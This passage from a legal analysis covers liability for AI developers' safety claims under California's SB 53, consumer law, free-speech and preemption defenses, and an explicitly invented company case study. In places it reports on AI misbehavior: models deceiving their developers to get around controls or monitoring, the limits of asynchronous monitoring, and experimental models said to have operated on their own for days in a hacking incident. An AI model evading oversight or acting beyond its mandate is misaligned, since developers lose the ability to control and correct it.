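But the company can change the commitment. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law lists subjects the framework must cover but mostly doesn't set standards the company has to meet. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summarized the duty as adopting a safety plan of your choice, changing it as needed and not violating it or lying about it.

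Specific commitments are much easier to enforce. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force. If a large developer did the same today, the attorney general could build a case by comparing the model's score with the limit, and the company would have to show that its framework contained the exception.

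#### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what it would do if its models became dangerous. Gallagher, writing about the Midas Project's own research, says that just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using that policy to comply with the law. According to Gallagher, the new document is much thinner and sets risk tiers without binding the company to any particular safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the older policy's core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

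Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. SB 53 could increase that pressure at any company with strict commitments, since admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger duties that the company is now legally required to perform. The ban would cover a denial, because it would be a statement about catastrophic risk.

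Using two documents probably limits what Anthropic has to comply with, but it doesn't let the company make false claims about the older one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so it would apply if Anthropic said it had followed that policy when it hadn't. The attorney general could also argue that the older policy is a frontier AI framework, since the legal definition covers any documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. That argument seems weaker, because the law appears to be written on the assumption that each developer has one framework.

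### Penalties and the UCL

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, but doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer made the same false claim in a system card, a launch post and an interview, a judge could count one violation or three. Three would raise the maximum penalty to $3 million.

Gallagher argues that the cap is too low to deter the largest companies. She cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. Publicity and the disclosure of internal records would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

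Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and according to the National Law Review, private parties can't sue under the act for noncompliance. But employees whose work concerns serious safety incidents can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting violations. Other plaintiffs would have to use the unlawful prong of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which allows claims based on violations of other laws.

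Private plaintiffs have a fairly good textual argument that they can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). SB 53's sentence about the attorney general limits who can recover "a civil penalty described in this section", not who can seek an injunction or restitution under another law. SB 53 also preserves existing rights and remedies. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly.

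A developer would reply that preserving existing remedies is different from creating new ones. Customers could already sue over a deceptive statement, but before SB 53 nobody could sue a company for breaking its own framework. On this view, letting private plaintiffs enforce the new duties would defeat the legislature's decision to rely on the attorney general. *Rose* makes this argument difficult to win, but no court has decided the question for SB 53.

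If courts allow borrowing, it would matter most for smaller frontier developers, because the attorney general or a district attorney could seek up to $2,500 per violation under the UCL for a false statement that carries no SB 53 penalty. It would also help the attorney general against large developers, since the UCL expressly authorizes injunctions and SB 53 doesn't expressly authorize them against false statements. Private plaintiffs would still have to show that they lost money or property because of the violation, and most people who read a statement about catastrophic risk don't buy anything because of it.

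### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented test of SB 53 so far is a dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that the release violated the law.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires several protections when a model reaches the "high" level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, lists tighter security, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, help for other organizations' defenders, and protections against misalignment when the company uses the model heavily for its own research. A misaligned model works against its developer, for example by deceiving it. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI hadn't put the protections against misalignment in place.

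Sam Altman wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was less certain in the system card but still chose to treat the model as high.

#### What OpenAI did and how it replied

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes many safeguards against misuse, including training the model to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitoring users' conversations. It describes less protection against the model itself. OpenAI had begun monitoring its internal use of such models five months earlier, but this monitoring was asynchronous, so it didn't check the model's actions before they took effect. OpenAI acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

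It argued that the framework didn't require those safeguards for this model. It wrote in the card that it had recently realized the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every high-level model needed them. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

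OpenAI told Fortune that the model hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. It also said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified the rules before the release either way.

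#### Was the model autonomous?

The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. But Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks. Working for a long time on an assigned task also differs from carrying out a secret plan against the company that assigned it.

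OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule that out, but it treated the lack of evidence of autonomy as enough reason not to apply the other safeguards. This inconsistency is probably the critics' best point, but it would be decisive only if the framework required the same caution about both abilities.

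#### Two possible violations

The attorney general could claim that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. If the framework required the safeguards for every high-level model, OpenAI comes close to admitting a violation in the system card. Good faith wouldn't be a defense, because that exception covers false statements, not failures to comply. An honest misreading could reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on severity.

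A judge would first have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and SB 53 calls for a liberal interpretation. But courts are reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. Reading ambiguity against the developer seems better suited to a document that the developer wrote itself, because otherwise developers would have a good reason to write vaguely.

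The other possible claim is that OpenAI made a misleading statement about its compliance. Gallagher points out that the system card's introduction refers to activating the safeguards associated with the high level, while the note about the ambiguous wording appears much later. Someone who read only the introduction would think that OpenAI had applied all of those safeguards. But OpenAI disclosed the missing protections and its reason for leaving them out in the same document, on the day of the release. This is good evidence that OpenAI acted in good faith, so the claim about misleading statements looks weaker than the claim about compliance.

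If the "intended meaning" in the note actually changed OpenAI's framework, the company had 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification. OpenAI would say that it had only clarified the framework.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any decision about GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

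### Enforcement since February 2026

The Hugging Face attack in July revived the dispute. OpenAI's experimental models had reportedly operated independently for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. His question is fair for those models, but the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

Nolan's July article also reports that several experts thought the models had reached the framework's highest level, "critical", at which OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. If the models had reached that level and OpenAI kept developing them without specifying those safeguards, it would have failed to comply with its framework. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework supported the view that the models were critical, but conceded that the wording left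 room for dispute. The framework refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were critical, and said it was conducting a review.

OpenAI chooses what goes into its framework, but SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. Nolan's description of the framework as a voluntary commitment is therefore no longer complete.

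According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a "critical safety incident". Developers have to report these incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Most kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it.

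Whether OpenAI had to report the incident doesn't decide whether it violated the ban on false statements, because the ban depends on what a developer said and the duty to report depends on what its model did. An incident too small to report could still prove that a statement about containment was false.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, these incidents would include conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. If developers also had to report what they found, the state could compare those reports with their public statements.

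California has not publicly relied on SB 53 in its later steps. When announcing the September subpoena, the California Attorney General added only that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. In *People v. OpenAI*, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 penalizes, but the complaint's caption doesn't cite that law. No one appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet.

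### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. As amended, it lets New York's attorney general sue large frontier developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so three violations could cost a developer $7 million in New York, compared with $3 million in California. Developers must also report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

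The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines, but for a narrower kind of falsehood. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for intentionally or negligently answering one of its formal requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. A separate rule covers misleading replies to national authorities, with a maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of revenue for large companies.

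These fines don't apply to what a developer tells the public in a launch post. A company could exaggerate its safeguards in an advertisement and answer the Commission truthfully without violating either rule, although European consumer law might still cover the advertisement.

The AI Act also uses a lower computing threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the SB 53 threshold but well above the European one.

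## What defendants can answer: free speech, federal preemption and disclaimers

A developer accused of making a false safety claim can answer that the claim was puffery or, under SB 53, that it was reasonable and made in good faith. Even if the claim was false, the developer could still win by showing that the First Amendment protects it or that federal law overrides the state law the developer allegedly broke. The developer can also point to a warning it published with the claim.

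### Commercial speech

The First Amendment protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. Commercial speech, such as advertising, has less protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), it is protected only if it concerns lawful activity and isn't misleading. To restrict commercial speech that meets this test, the government must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary. A state can therefore ban misleading advertising outright, so a developer's free speech defense usually depends on showing that its statement wasn't commercial.

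That is hard to show in California. In the 1990s, critics accused the factories that made Nike's shoes of underpaying workers and exposing them to toxic chemicals. Nike denied this in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the UCL, alleging that the denials were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. The California Supreme Court rejected that defense by four votes to three in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002).

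The court looked at the speaker, the audience and the content. A statement is commercial if a seller makes it to likely buyers or people who influence them, such as reporters, and it asserts facts about the seller's products or operations to promote sales. It doesn't have to look like an advertisement or describe the product.

How a developer tests its models is a fact about its operations, much like how Nike's suppliers treated their workers. If OpenAI promised constant oversight of its tests partly to reassure customers, a San Francisco judge would have to follow *Kasky* and would probably treat the promise as commercial speech.

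The best argument against this result is Justice Ming Chin's objection, in dissent, that Nike's critics had full protection while Nike risked liability for any factual mistake. AI companies face the same imbalance. The Midas Project would generally owe OpenAI damages for a false accusation only if it knew the accusation was false or was reckless about whether it was true, but OpenAI can violate the UCL by making an honest mistake. The majority replied that a company can check facts about its own business more easily than anyone else, and that the profit motive will lead it to keep speaking publicly.

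That reply is convincing for a claim like "we tried 1,000 attacks", but weaker for "our model does not deceive its overseers", which the developer may be no more able to verify than its critics. However, the California Supreme Court has since rejected most of this argument in *Serova v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2022), where a buyer alleged that an imitator had sung some of the songs on a posthumous Michael Jackson album. The court unanimously held that a seller's statement doesn't stop being commercial because the seller lacked knowledge or the statement is hard to verify.

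The US Supreme Court agreed to review *Kasky* but dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding it, as *Nike v. Kasky and the Definition of Commercial Speech* recounts. Courts outside California don't have to follow *Kasky*, and the Supreme Court could still adopt a narrower test.

Sony raised its defense in *Serova* through California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets a defendant seek early dismissal of a weak suit over speech on a public issue. The statute doesn't apply to suits by public prosecutors, so OpenAI can't use it against the attorney general. OpenAI could try it against private plaintiffs, but the legislature has also excluded many statements companies make about their own products from the statute's protection.

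### Essays, research papers and system cards

*Kasky* left policy arguments fully protected. Suppose a chief executive publishes an essay arguing that governments should license frontier models, and adds that his company has never released a model without outside testing. Nobody can sue him over the argument. But the sentence about testing is probably commercial speech if he wrote it partly for customers, and he can't protect it by putting it in a political essay.

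He could answer that he was writing for legislators. He might also cite the trial court's ruling in *Serova*, which treated an open letter to fans from the Jackson estate's lawyer as noncommercial, although the letter defended the disputed songs. The buyer didn't appeal that part of the ruling, so no higher court reviewed it, and other judges don't have to follow it.

Research papers have stronger protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), two companies sold rival treatments for premature babies with underdeveloped lungs. One company paid for a study, published in a leading journal, that associated its product with a 20% lower death rate. Its rival sued, complaining that the article left out data suggesting that the babies given that product were healthier to begin with. A federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case. According to *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under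 Lanham Act* (Tushnet, 2013), the court held that a conclusion isn't false advertising if the data are genuine, the article describes the data and methods accurately, and scientists legitimately disagree about the subject. The company could also circulate excerpts, as long as it didn't misstate the article's conclusions.

This would help a developer whose paper concludes that its model doesn't scheme against its overseers, because other researchers can read the methods and object. It wouldn't help a developer that invented results or misdescribed its tests.

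The protection is also weaker when a developer repeats its science in sales material. In *Eastman v. PlastiPure* (2014), a company published research on chemicals leaching from plastics, then used it in a sales brochure to criticize a competitor's plastic. Tushnet (2014), in *scientific claims in ordinary ads aren’t protected opinion*, explains that the Fifth Circuit distinguished *ONY* because the competitor was suing over advertisements aimed at nonscientists, not over the journal article. A developer might therefore be safe when it reports a disputed conclusion in a paper but liable when it repeats that conclusion on a sales page without the caveats.

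A system card falls between a scientific paper and an advertisement. It resembles a paper, but it usually hasn't been peer reviewed and it also helps sell the model. A court would probably treat its statements about which tests the company ran as factual commercial claims, and be more cautious about its conclusions on open scientific questions.

Developers could also argue that the commercial and noncommercial speech in a system card is inseparable. Under *Kasky*, the two might be inseparable where the law forces a company to combine them, and SB 53 now makes developers publish some of what goes into a card. The state could answer that the law requires developers to disclose risks but doesn't require them to describe those risks inaccurately.

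A developer might also claim free speech protection for what its chatbot writes. In the 2025 Garcia case against Character.AI, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. That question matters mainly when plaintiffs allege that the chatbot's messages, rather than the company's own statements, were deceptive.

### What *X Corp. v. Bonta* means for safety reports

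The First Amendment also limits what a state can force a company to publish. A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A company that left out or misrepresented required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were probably noncommercial speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. The court found that the state could have promoted transparency by narrower means. For example, the state might have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them define those categories publicly (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of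 California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*).

A developer challenging SB 53 could argue that the law's required risk summaries are similar, because they make companies take a position on a disputed subject using the state's definition of catastrophic risk. The developer could also cite a second Ninth Circuit decision, described in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). The court blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content.

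California has a good reply to a free-speech challenge, because SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks and the *X Corp.* court suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing policies. Safety reports also concern the physical dangers of the company's own product, not the merits of what other people post. The duty to publish a framework therefore looks safer than the duty to summarize risk assessments, which calls for more judgment.

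The first ruling on an AI transparency law concerned another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, and on March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, declined to do so. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which courts often use for factual disclosures, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed. In July, the attorney general told the Ninth Circuit that the disclosures were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

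A win for xAI could make it easier for developers to stay silent, but it wouldn't let them deceive customers. It might affect deception cases mainly by leaving plaintiffs with fewer documents to compare with the marketing.

SB 53's ban on false statements raises a separate free speech issue because it doesn't force anyone to speak. A developer could challenge it under *Alvarez* because it also covers noncommercial speech, such as an interview about AI policy. The state would answer that the ban is much narrower than the medals law. It covers only material falsehoods about a dangerous product, exempts reasonable mistakes made in good faith, and carries no criminal penalty.

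Developers can also invoke the limits on compelled speech in ordinary consumer suits. *Does the Compelled Speech Doctrine Limit the Duty to Disclose Product Defects* argues that these limits can sometimes restrict California claims over a company's failure to disclose a defect. The argument is weaker against a half-truth claim, because the company can comply by withdrawing the misleading sentence.

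### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law if Congress expressly says so, if nobody can obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. A president can't preempt state law simply by issuing an order.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told federal agencies to act against state AI laws. On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to challenge those laws in court, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11 to identify "onerous" state laws. It also directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

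The order named only one state law, Colorado's, which required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued to block it on April 9, and Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado has since replaced the law with a revised one. Neither argument would help a developer accused of lying about its safeguards.

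#### The FTC's theory

The FTC proposed its policy statement on July 1 by a vote of 2-0. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have led customers to expect answers that are as accurate as the technology allows, so a company that secretly steers its model toward another goal, such as an ideological one, deceives them. A state that makes companies liable for discriminatory results may push them to do this. The FTC argues that Section 5 preempts state law to the extent that the law requires a company to deceive people.

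Developers could try to extend this to safety. If a company advertised that its chatbot always directs suicidal users to a crisis line, and a state sued because it sometimes doesn't, the company might argue that the state is pressuring it to change the chatbot's answers. But the company could settle the complaint by correcting the advertisement and leaving the chatbot alone. The FTC's theory also has little to do with most safeguards. Spencer Fane (2026) notes that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks don't concern the agency.

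Critics doubt that the theory works even against Colorado. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that a company doesn't deceive anyone by complying with state law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the FTC can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. A company could also obey both laws in most cases by telling users what it had changed. These objections seem strong, especially since a policy statement isn't a binding rule. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of the statement.

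The proposal favors plaintiffs who sue over false claims. Sayyed (2026) criticizes other parts of it but agrees with the FTC that AI companies are not exempt from Section 5. A general consumer statute such as the UCL also bans deception, so a company can obey both state and federal law by telling the truth.

| State law | What it requires | Exposure to preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's revised AI law | Makes companies potentially liable for discriminatory outcomes | High; the FTC uses it as its main example |
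| SB 53's publication duties | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries | Moderate; a national AI law might replace them |
| SB 53's ban on false statements | Don't mislead anyone about catastrophic risk | Moderate; it doesn't conflict with Section 5, but Congress could displace it with the rest of SB 53 |
| The UCL and similar statutes | Don't deceive the public | Low, unless Congress preempts very broadly |

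#### What Congress could do

Congress does not appear to have passed a law preempting state AI safety rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The national legislative framework for AI that the White House published in March 2026 is not a statute.

The effect of any future federal act would depend heavily on its wording. When Congress deregulated airlines, it preempted state laws "relating to" rates, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this provision stopped state attorneys general from using general consumer laws against allegedly deceptive fare advertisements. A similar phrase about AI models could block even an ordinary deception suit. If Congress preempted only state laws that specifically regulate AI development, SB 53 might be preempted while *People v. OpenAI*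 continued.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability as publishers of information that someone else provided. It is a poor defense for a developer's safety claims, because the developer wrote them.

The closest appellate case is probably *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024). Yolo ran an anonymous messaging app and promised to unmask and ban users who harassed others. A teenager died by suicide after other users bullied him, and the plaintiffs alleged that Yolo had ignored its promise. The Ninth Circuit let the misrepresentation claims proceed but held that Section 230 barred the product liability claims. An AI developer could perhaps use the Section 230 holding, but it would first have to show that someone else provided what its chatbot wrote. No appeals court seems to have accepted that argument.

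### When a disclaimer is enough

Developers often accompany safety claims with warnings, such as terms of use stating that a chatbot's answers can be wrong or a system card listing dozens of known failures. A developer can fairly argue that readers should consider its claims together with these warnings, and that it did not hide its model's weaknesses if it published them.

A disclaimer works best as a defense when the headline claim is ambiguous. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered a shampoo labeled "Nature Fusion". The front of the bottle didn't clearly promise that the shampoo was all natural, so the court let the back label settle the question. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the same court let parents sue over a snack whose package showed pictures of fruits it didn't contain. The court did not expect shoppers to check the small print to find out that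 the front of the box was misleading.

If a developer calls its new model "safer" and links to a card that defines the word and shows the results, the card probably helps the developer's defense. But if the headline is "blocks every request for help with weapons", disclosing in a footnote that the developer tested only English requests contradicts the headline and probably doesn't fix the misleading claim.

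Under the FTC's proposed statement, an AI company's disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what customers expect. A disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, as Arnold & Porter explains, and a single notice that later marketing obscures may not be either. The FTC wrote this standard for models with hidden objectives, but it follows from the usual net-impression test.

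Terms of use protect a developer better against customers than against regulators. A developer can use them to disclaim warranties and limit the damages a business customer can recover for breach of contract. But an attorney general hasn't agreed to those terms, and California law doesn't let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud. OpenAI's reply to the Raines that their son had broken its terms may be relevant to who caused his death, but not to whether OpenAI's public assurances were true.

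Two companies negotiating a large contract have more freedom to use disclaimers. Delaware courts will generally enforce a sophisticated buyer's clear statement that it didn't rely on anything outside the contract. A developer might use such a clause to defeat a fraud claim over a launch post, but not over a lie in the contract itself.

A disclaimer can also be a remedy. The Supreme Court has held that states can't completely ban speech that is only potentially misleading if a narrower rule would fix the problem. A developer that publishes an accurate but confusing refusal rate could therefore ask a judge to let it keep the figure and add an explanation. Pieces got much the same result in its settlement with Texas.

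### When the claim was true at first

A developer may be able to show that its claim was accurate when made. This is a good defense to a securities suit over a statement about the past, though appeals courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that later becomes misleading. The defense is weak in a consumer suit if the claim is still on a sales page.

Liability can depend on how the developer words a claim. "This version refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in our March tests" stays true after the next update, while "refuses 99% of harmful requests" may not.

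## One safety claim tested under each law

Larkfield, an AI company, and all the figures about it are invented. It had $2 billion in revenue in 2025 and trained its newest model with 3 × 10^26 operations, so it is a large frontier developer under SB 53. When Larkfield released the model in March 2026, it claimed on its launch page that the safeguards "block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons".

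The 99% figure came from a test of 1,000 single prompts, of which 10 got through. Before the launch, Larkfield had finished an internal test of 400 realistic conversations, of which 48, or 12%, got through, but it left that result off the page. In July it filed for a share offering and repeated the 99% figure in its registration statement, again omitting the result of the second test.

Chance can't explain the difference between the two results. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is between about 0.5% and 1.8% for prompts like those in the first test, and between about 9% and 16% for conversations like those in the second.

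### What readers would take the claim to mean

"Block 99%" is a measurable factual claim, so Larkfield can't dismiss it as puffery. The page doesn't say "we believe" or "we aim to", so the claim isn't an opinion or a promise.

Whether the claim is false depends on which requests it covers. Larkfield will say it meant the requests in its test, and 990 out of 1,000 is 99%. But the page doesn't mention a test, so a reasonable reader would think of the requests people actually make, some of which are conversations. If a tenth of them are, the overall failure rate is about 2.1%, and if half are, it is 6.5%. The true block rate would round to 99% only if conversations made up less than about 4.5% of requests. Larkfield's usage records might show the real share, so an investigator would ask for them early.

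The closest precedent for the omission is probably the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the pelvic mesh case. One brochure listed a few risks and referred patients to an attachment for a "complete description of risks", but the attachment left out nearly all the most severe ones, including debilitating chronic pain. The court thought this painted a "distorted and overly-rosy picture" of the implant's safety. Larkfield never said its page was complete, which makes the page somewhat less misleading. Still, readers who see one number will assume the company doesn't have a much worse one for the same safeguards.

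### The evidence and who knew about it

The first test is good evidence for a claim about single prompts but poor evidence for a claim about requests in general, especially since Larkfield's own more realistic test contradicts the general claim. Larkfield could reply that the second test was flawed, for example because the graders counted harmless answers as failures. That would be a serious argument if someone at the company had written it down before launch, but much less convincing if nobody had criticized the test until the company received a subpoena.

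Materiality is easy to show in a consumer case, because the FTC presumes it for safety claims. The gap between 99% and 88% is also large, since it means 120 failures per thousand requests instead of 10.

Fraud depends mainly on what the people responsible for the page knew. If the safety team never sent the second result to anyone involved in the launch, Larkfield may have been careless but not dishonest. If an executive saw both results and wrote "let's use the 99% one", that email would be strong evidence of scienter.

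Larkfield might say its lawyers and scientists had carefully reviewed the page. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon made a similar argument for a lower penalty, but the California Court of Appeal answered that internal vetting tended to show that the omissions were deliberate. The review would help Larkfield only if the reviewers hadn't seen the second result.

SB 53 also makes it harder for executives to remain unaware of suspected violations. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to let employees who assess serious risks report suspected violations anonymously. The developer must generally share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a tester had complained about the launch page in March, the directors should have known about the complaint by the time they signed the registration statement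 in July.

### The FTC's case

The FTC would have a strong case on substantiation. Workado advertised an accuracy figure from a test on the wrong kind of text. Larkfield similarly relied on single-prompt tests, but it had also run the more relevant test. The agency wouldn't have to prove how often the safeguards fail in real use.

The regulator's weak point is the remedy. For a first violation, it would probably get an order requiring better evidence for future claims, but no money unless Larkfield agreed to pay. The case would depend on Larkfield's test plans, particularly anything explaining why it advertised the result for single prompts or showing whether its staff thought those prompts resembled real use.

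### The investors' case

Once the registration statement takes effect, people who buy the registered shares can sue over the 99% figure without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters could defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably. An underwriter who asked Larkfield "have you run any other tests?" would have a much better defense than one who didn't, and if Larkfield answered "no", that answer would be important evidence against the company.

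It is harder to show that the figure mattered to investors. Shareholders mostly care about revenue, so they may not mind whether the safeguards block 99% or 88% of these requests unless the lower number would lose Larkfield contracts or lead a regulator to restrict the model. The best evidence would be how the share price moved when the second result became public.

Suppose Larkfield sold 50 million shares at $40, and the price fell to $38 and stayed there after a newspaper reported the second test. Buyers who kept their shares would have lost $100 million in total. If Larkfield proved that half of the fall came from a general drop in technology shares, the buyers could recover $50 million. If the price had barely moved, they would recover little, and a judge might also doubt that the figure was material.

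Investors who bought shares privately after reading the launch page would have to sue under Rule 10b-5. They would need evidence like the executive's email to prove scienter, and would also have to show that they relied on the page.

### The California attorney general's case

Under the UCL, the attorney general would need to show only that the page was likely to mislead the public. The two test reports and a copy of the page might be nearly enough to show this.

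Larkfield might answer that state officials had received its safety reports and never objected. Ethicon argued that the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed some of its instructions and decided not to demand changes to others. The California Court of Appeal rejected this defense because a regulator's failure to prohibit something doesn't make it lawful.

The amount of the penalty is much less certain. Larkfield has 200,000 subscribers in California, so at the UCL's maximum of $2,500 for each, the ceiling is $500 million. Adding a claim under the False Advertising Law could double that to $1 billion.

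A court would almost certainly award far less, partly because it probably wouldn't count every subscriber. In the 1979 newspaper case, the appeals court counted readers rather than a paper's whole circulation, because one advertisement in the Los Angeles Times could otherwise have cost a real estate agent more than $2.5 billion. Later courts have counted every copy when the seller targeted a particular group. For example, a lawyer who mailed misleading letters to homeowners had to pay for each letter, and Ethicon had to pay for each brochure aimed at patients with certain conditions.

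Larkfield's launch page was open to anyone, so it is more like the newspaper advertisement. The table assumes that 3% of the Californian subscribers opened the page and that it stayed online for 120 days. The last column uses the rate from the Johnson & Johnson case.

| What the judge counts | Violations | At $2,500 each | At $1,250 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Californian subscriber | 200,000 | $500 million | $250 million |
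| Subscribers who opened the page | 6,000 | $15 million | $7.5 million |
| Days the page was online | 120 | $300,000 | $150,000 |

If Larkfield had emailed the claim to all 200,000 subscribers, the judge could reasonably count each email, and the first row would be much more realistic. The penalty would therefore depend more on the company's mailing and web records than on any facts about biology.

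The judge would also have to set the penalty for each violation. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the trial judge chose $1,250, half the maximum, after finding that the company had knowingly hidden grave risks for 17 years. Larkfield's page was online for four months and may have hurt nobody, so a much lower penalty per violation seems likely.

Finally, the constitutional limit on excessive fines would make an award near the ceiling hard to defend. Courts consider the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties under similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay. Ethicon's penalty was less than 1% of the $70.4 billion net worth of its parent company, Johnson & Johnson, whereas $500 million is a quarter of Larkfield's annual revenue. Larkfield could also point out that SB 53, which the legislature wrote for statements like this one, caps the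 penalty at $1 million per violation. An award in the low millions seems much more likely than one in the hundreds of millions.

### Customers and competitors

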